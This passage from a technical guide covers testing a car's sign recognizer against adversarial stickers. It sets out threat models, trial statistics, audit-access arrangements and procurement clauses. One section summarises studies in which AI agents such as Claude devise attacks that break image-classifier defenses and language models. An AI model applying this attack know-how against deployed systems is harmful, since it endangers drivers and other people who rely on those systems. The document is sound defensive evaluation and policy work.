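independent ones. Thirty drives in three afternoons, with r = 0.5, are worth about 5.5, and no successes would then leave a rate of 42% plausible. It is better to make a few drives on each of many days, with different signs, speeds and light.

Spreading the drives over many stickers leaves too few drives per sticker to rule out an effective one. If each of six stickers fails on all five of its drives, the tester has 30 failures, but the best sticker could still work 45% of the time, and an owner would find it and use it. The tester should use a first round of drives to pick the most promising sticker and a fresh round to measure it, because the sticker that does best in the first round may do so partly by luck.

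### A one-page plan for the sign recognizer

All the numbers in this plan are invented. The car brakes and changes speed on its own when it reads a sign, and anyone can buy the car, so the decision is based on the white-box results. The plan covers two dangerous outcomes, in which the car drives through a stop sign that a sticker hides or speeds up because a sticker fakes a higher limit.

| Attacker | What they have | Budget for each sticker |
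|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The weights and the software around the model | 20,000 gradient steps from each of 10 starting points; three weeks of an engineer's time to adapt the attack |
| Owner | A car on a bench that shows one label every 5 seconds | 20,000 labels, or about 28 hours, starting from surrogate stickers |
| Vandal | Public models and no feedback | Six surrogates, two of them defended and none trained on the supplier's images |

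| Step | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The car reads at least 99% of 2,000 recorded approaches correctly, and blank stickers make no noticeable difference |
| Check on the white-box attack | Neither the owner nor the vandal beats the extractor by more than 2 points on the recorded approaches; otherwise, repair the attack and repeat |
| Physical trials | The best sticker for each attacker and outcome, six in all, causes no dangerous action in 60 drives over 20 sessions |

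| Trigger for retesting | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone leaks or extracts the weights | White-box attack with ten times the budget, then physical trials |
| A new public sign-reading model appears | Transfer and query attacks |
| The supplier changes the weights, quantization or preprocessing | Everything |
| Someone publishes an attack on a similar defense | White-box attack, adapted to include the new idea |
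| The carmaker uses the readings for something new | The list of dangerous outcomes, then physical trials |

The six stickers need 360 drives. At three minutes each, that is 18 hours of driving, though it takes 20 separate sessions.

Sixty drives without a failure indicate a true failure rate below 5%, but requiring this result also rejects many good products. A sticker that works 1% of the time has a 55% chance of causing no failures in 60 drives. If all six stickers work 1% of the time, the car has a 3% chance of passing. Allowing one failure in 93 drives gives the same assurance about the 5% limit, and the car passes 76% of the time against a sticker with a 1% rate. The supplier should choose between the two rules before the first drive, since relaxing the rule after a failure defeats its purpose.

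### Reading a mixed result

Suppose that the baseline is fine and the attacks give these results, also invented:

| | Recorded approaches misread, first run | After repairing the white-box attack | Stop sign hidden on the track | Fake limit obeyed on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 4% | 41% | 0 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Owner | 22% | 22% | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Vandal | 3% | 3% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

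In the first run, the owner beat the extractor by 18 points. The engineers traced the gap to an error: they had computed gradients through the quantized model's rounding. Once they fixed it, the extractor's rate rose from 4% to 41%. If they had run only the white-box attack, they would have sent a weak sticker to the track and might well have passed the car.

The car fails the plan because of the fake limits. The supplier might argue that its weights are well encrypted, so the extractor's result shouldn't count. It would need laboratory evidence to support that, and the car would still fail because the owner's sticker also worked twice. With two successes in 60 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

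The car passes the hidden-stop-sign test. Each of the three stickers probably hides the sign less than 5% of the time, if the test sessions were independent. A different sticker design might work more often, so the report should state the size of the white-box budget next to the result.

The supplier could make the car ignore any limit more than 20 km/h above the one on its map. Repeating the trials with the old sticker would prove little, because an attacker who knows the rule would fake a limit exactly 20 km/h above the map's. The engineers therefore have to design a new sticker that does this and drive past it on days not used in the earlier trials. They also have to decide whether an extra 20 km/h is dangerous on those roads.

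### AI agents as attack writers

Adapting attacks takes skilled labor, and AI agents can now do some of it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched 612,495 papers for image-classifier defenses whose code still ran, ended up with 51 implementations, and added 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. Each agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

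The agent worked through the same steps as a human attacker. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models on real code:

| Step | Real defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a single gradient step work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The success rate was 21%. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found the right repair, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions of the defenses but only about 13% of the real ones, so results on tidy code don't reliably predict results on a supplier's code.

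These models are now several generations old, and newer work suggests that agents have improved. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code a library of published attacks and a script that scored new ones, and let them work unattended. The agents devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, but they did much worse without the library. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) used agents to attack image classifiers, which is closer to perception. The agents mix three known attacks and adjust the settings for each picture, and the researchers report better transfer between architectures.

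An agent has broken 11 real defenses with no human tuning the attack to each one, so the 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" is now too strong. But Claudini's agents improved attacks on a fixed task, which is easier than finding the weak point of an unfamiliar defense, and neither 2026 paper tests agents on the code of a whole perception system.

AI agents make the digital stages cheaper. In AutoAdvExBench, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 depending on the model, so dozens of attempts cost less than a day of an engineer's time. A tester can easily confirm a success by running the altered images through the perception model. A failure is weak evidence that the model is robust, because agents still can't break most of the defenses that people can, so the plan's three weeks of engineering should stay in the budget. Attackers can use the same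 agents, which is a reason to lower the expertise points in a feasibility rating.

The 360 drives cost as much as before, and they will make up a growing share of the total cost. A supplier that keeps its attack scripts and recorded approaches can rerun the digital stages whenever a stronger agent comes out. It then needs to book the track only if the agent finds a sticker that works better than the old ones.

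## Testing a procured product when the maker withholds the model

The supplier can run every stage of that plan because it has the sign recognizer's weights. A carmaker that buys the camera, an authority that approves the car or an outside assessor may have only the finished product and its manual. They can still drive past signs with stickers on them, send queries and build attacks on surrogate models, but they can't run the white-box attack, the stage that can rule out the most attackers.

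### How a clean result can mislead

A buyer may have a few weeks for testing, while attackers have as long as the car stays on the road. In that time, a determined attacker can buy a unit, extract the model and gain better access than the tester had. In the invented results for the sign recognizer, the owner's attack caused misreadings on 22% of approaches, and the extractor's stickers caused them on 41%. A buyer without the weights would have mistaken 22% for the worst case.

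The gap between black-box and white-box robustness can be much wider. PubDef, the defense trained against public models, held up well against transfer attacks and, with added noise, against query attacks, but it failed completely against a white-box attack. A buyer limited to black-box tests could easily mistake such a model for one of the most robust available.

One useful test imitates the effect of a successful attack, which requires no access to the model. A perfect sticker would make the car read a 50 km/h sign as 80, so the tester can put up a real 80 sign on a closed track where the car's map gives 50. Similarly, removing a stop sign imitates a perfect hiding attack. With the warehouse robot, the tester can cover the camera and check that the laser scanner stops the robot. If the product stays safe, it matters much less how well an attacker knows the model, at least for the errors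 the tester imitated. Otherwise, the product's safety depends on the model's robustness, and the buyer has good reason to ask for more access.

### The argument for giving assessors more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need white-box access. They also want assessors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Their paper reviews earlier research on AI systems in general, much of it on language models.

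Casper and colleagues' discussion of attacks applies best to perception models, because an attacker can follow a gradient through pixel values in small steps. Gradients are harder to use on text, which consists of separate words. They also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

If a car doesn't adopt a fake speed limit created by a sticker, the sticker may have failed to fool the recognizer, or the car may have used the limit stored in its map instead. An assessor who can observe only the car's behavior can't tell which happened, and the difference matters on a new road that isn't on the map yet.

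Casper and colleagues want assessors to be able to fine-tune a model, because a little extra training can bring back harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove. This matters less for a sign recognizer, which has no such abilities to uncover. They also recommend attacks on a network's internal values instead of its input, and cite work suggesting that vision models that resist these attacks also resist ordinary ones. They call this an active area of research, so a buyer shouldn't accept it in place of tests with stickers.

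*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that it carries fewer risks than stronger access and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The second advantage is considerable for a car, because a test on the weights alone leaves out the camera, the preprocessing and the memory for signs. But it holds only if the maker hasn't specially prepared the test unit, so the buyer should get one from an ordinary dealer. The two papers are compatible, since an assessor needs the weights to design the strongest sticker and the whole car to measure its effect.

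Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people then trust a product on false grounds. An assessor who had no access to the model's weights should therefore say so next to the result.

### Why makers refuse

Makers worry that an audit will leak trade secrets, since a competitor with the weights would benefit from the maker's years of data collection. Casper and colleagues add that makers also have a motive to avoid audits because they could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or legal liability.

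A maker has reason to fear a leak if the weights leave its premises, because each additional copy could be stolen. Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce this risk to about the level the maker already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

A maker of a product on open sale has a weaker case for withholding the model, because every unit it sells already contains a copy of the weights. If it answers that the hardware protects those copies, the buyer should ask for the laboratory evidence. If the evidence is good, the white-box result matters less to the decision. If there is none, the maker can't prove that it has kept the weights from its customers, yet it is refusing to show them to a few assessors. The contractor for the military drone and the face-matching provider can object more convincingly, since an attacker can't buy a product that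 contains their weights.

### Between refusal and disclosure

Several arrangements give the tester more than a finished product without handing over the model.

| Arrangement | What the tester can conclude | What the maker exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The maker runs the attacks and the buyer watches | The model resists the attacks that the maker chose to run | The results and the attack settings |
| The buyer's team uses the weights in a secure room at the maker's site | As much as the maker's own engineers could in the same time | Whatever the team remembers or smuggles out |
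| An interface returns scores | The model resists score-based attacks up to the permitted number of queries | Material for training a copy |
| An interface returns gradients | The model resists gradient attacks, if the limits allow enough steps | Much better material for a copy |
| An independent laboratory holds the weights | As much as in the secure room, repeatable after each update | A second place to steal the weights from |
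| The maker supplies a surrogate | Success on the product shows a weakness; failure shows little | Nearly as much as the weights, if the surrogate is a close match |

Watching the maker's tests is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to abuse, and even honest engineers tend to attack their own defenses weakly. A witness can ask for two of the usual checks on the spot: an attack with no limit on the changes, and a query attack for comparison. The witness should also bring images the maker hasn't seen, because a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them and leave the flaw in place, as Casper and colleagues note. Afterwards, the buyer can try the stickers from the test on a separately bought unit to check whether the maker tested the model it sells.

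On-site access has precedents in more sensitive fields. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. But the plan for the sign recognizer gives an engineer three weeks to adapt the attack, so in a two-day visit the engineer could run little more than a standard attack with standard settings.

An interface lets the tester work remotely, but its designer has to think carefully about what the answers reveal. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel value xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, and the interface returns the product pⱼ. The tester chose the pixel values, so

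wⱼ = pⱼ / xⱼ

and one division recovers each weight. Casper and colleagues give products of this kind as an example of information that looks harmless but may allow someone to reconstruct the model. Gradients need care as well. If a model's score were simply w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, its gradient would be the list of weights, and a single query would give away everything except b. A deep network is much harder to reconstruct, but each gradient for a 224-pixel color image still contains 150,528 numbers, compared with a single label. The white-box attack in the plan takes 200,000 steps, which comes to about 30 billion numbers.

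The tester rarely needs to see the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the tester develops tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submits the tests for the developer to run on the real ones. For a sign recognizer, the maker's server could run the tester's attack program and return only the finished stickers and their success rates. The maker would have to inspect the program first, in case it hides weights in its output. The tester would have to trust that the server ran the right model, but could check by trying the stickers on a purchased unit. This looks like the best compromise for most products, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing interfaces that are both flexible and secure is an unsolved research problem.

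An independent laboratory is more useful for products that change often, because it can repeat the test on each new version without another negotiation. But a laboratory that holds several makers' model weights is an attractive target for thieves, and one that depends on makers' fees has a reason to please them. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, which US law addresses with rules on auditor independence.

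In RAND's experiment, an attacker with the training data and architecture did almost as much damage as one who also had the weights. If the maker supplies a surrogate similar enough to the product for a good test, leaking it would therefore be nearly as dangerous as leaking the model itself. A surrogate that is safe to hand out may be too different from the product to test with. The maker can also influence the result through its choice of surrogate, for instance by supplying an undefended one for a defended product.

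### What procurement rules provide

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) requires US civilian agencies to buy AI under contracts that oblige vendors to provide "the access and time necessary" for independent evaluation. The agency must use its own test data and should keep the data from the vendor. It may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The memo doesn't specify whether this access includes weights or gradients, so a vendor can argue that a black-box interface is enough.

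Many perception products fall outside the memo. It excludes components of national security systems, which probably include the military drone. It also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, if they are widely available and have substantial uses other than AI. An ordinary car with a sign recognizer seems to meet both conditions. Of the four invented products, the memo clearly covers only the face-matching service.

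The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, briefly proposed a broader clause. The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered AI systems of every kind. It would have required contractors to provide interfaces through which the government could run its own benchmarks automatically, and to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days of access to a major new model before it replaced the old one. These would still have been black-box tests, run on the system as deployed.

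After industry criticism, GSA limited the June draft to large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The clause it issued on September 28, effective October 19, is narrower still. It applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data passes through it (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The government keeps the right to run automated assessments and may suspend use at any time (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). A service that describes images in words might count as a language model, but a detector that draws boxes around objects wouldn't.

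The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods, and *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) lists "model visibility" among the topics of a companion guidebook. But a guidebook does not give a program office the right to a contractor's model, so the contract has to grant it.

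Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* explains that the department's manual on contractor data distinguishes between access to data in a contractor's repository, delivery of the data into government custody, and the right to use it. A license to use the weights helps little if nobody listed them among the items to deliver or make accessible. A buyer can also ask for access without delivery, which is close to the secure-room arrangement and easier for a maker to accept.

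The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include an audit right that public bodies can put in their contracts. The clauses are a voluntary working document and don't represent the Commission's official position. A buyer who uses them may audit the supplier once a year and after any "substantial modification", interview its staff and visit its premises. An annex lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses that the supplier's security measures may address, but leaves the parties to specify the measures.

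The clauses don't list the weights among what a supplier must provide. A buyer could argue that they belong to the "information necessary to demonstrate compliance", but it would be better to settle this before signing. Yet the clauses do require the supplier to hand over training data on request, unless the parties agree otherwise. A buyer with the training images and the design documents could train a very close surrogate. A supplier that noticed this might prefer to offer supervised access to the weights.

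### Carmakers and their suppliers

Carmakers are large, expert customers with a legal duty to manage risks along their supply chains, yet they often lack basic information about the parts they buy. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that carmakers and suppliers typically share only the bare minimum about their risk assessments. The results are sensitive because they describe how to attack the product, and Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging them. They drew on their own project work and on discussions with practitioners at seven or more automotive companies, which is better evidence that the problem exists than of how widespread it is.

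Choosing a threat model for the sign recognizer requires information from both the supplier and the carmaker. The supplier knows how well it has protected the weights and which public model it started from, and the carmaker knows whether the car brakes in response to a reading. Suppliers often develop components using generic assumptions about where they will be installed. A supplier that assumed a dashboard display may have tested only against an owner with a few stickers. The carmaker then receives a "low risk" rating based on that test, even though it has connected the camera to the brakes.

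Grimm and colleagues propose that the carmaker and supplier specify what they will share, and how, in their cybersecurity interface agreement, which divides security work between them. If they share results, the agreement should also name the method used to produce them. For attack feasibility, the supplier should share the points for each factor as well as the final rating. The carmaker can then see whether the rating depends on the 11 points given because the model's weights are secret, and remove those points if it disagrees.

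### Terms to settle before signing

The contract should specify how testers will access the model and the limits on that access, including the number of gradient steps or queries, the weeks available and the right to take away finished adversarial stickers. A promise of "reasonable access" lets the maker decide what is reasonable. The access should cover the preprocessing and the quantized version that ships, as well as the model on the training servers.

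GSA's clause is a poor template for requiring notice of leaks. According to Mondaq, it requires contractors to report incidents that may affect government data, so theft of the weights alone might not trigger it. A buyer of a perception product needs to be told within days when the maker discovers or credibly suspects that the model has been stolen or successfully extracted. Such a requirement would prevent further delay before the buyer finds out, though it wouldn't help the maker notice a leak sooner.

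**Notice of model changes.** GSA's contractors have seven days to report a change that makes the model materially worse, as Will explains. That is too late for a car, because someone must first discover the deterioration. The plan's physical trials take 20 sessions, or almost three weeks at one session a day, so the 30 days of advance access in GSA's first draft would be about right. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with testing afterwards. The Commission's definition of a substantial modification is too narrow for this purpose, because it excludes changes the supplier planned in its original assessment. Any change to the weights, quantization or preprocessing should count. The Executive Office of the President encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one falls short.

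The Commission's clauses require documentation of any third-party pre-trained systems and how the supplier modified them. For a perception model built on a published base model, this should include the base model's exact version and which layers the supplier retrained. The buyer needs the base model's name to build a realistic surrogate, but can promise to keep it confidential.

Under the European Commission's clauses, the buyer pays for the auditor and gives the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but owes no fee if the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. This works only if the contract sets a numerical pass mark, such as no dangerous action in 60 drives, because the two sides could argue for months over an "appropriate level" of robustness. For later retests, it seems fair for the supplier to pay after a leak on its side or a change to the model, and for the buyer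 to pay when it uses the readings for a new purpose. The two sides should agree in advance how to split the cost of retesting after a new attack is published, since neither caused it.
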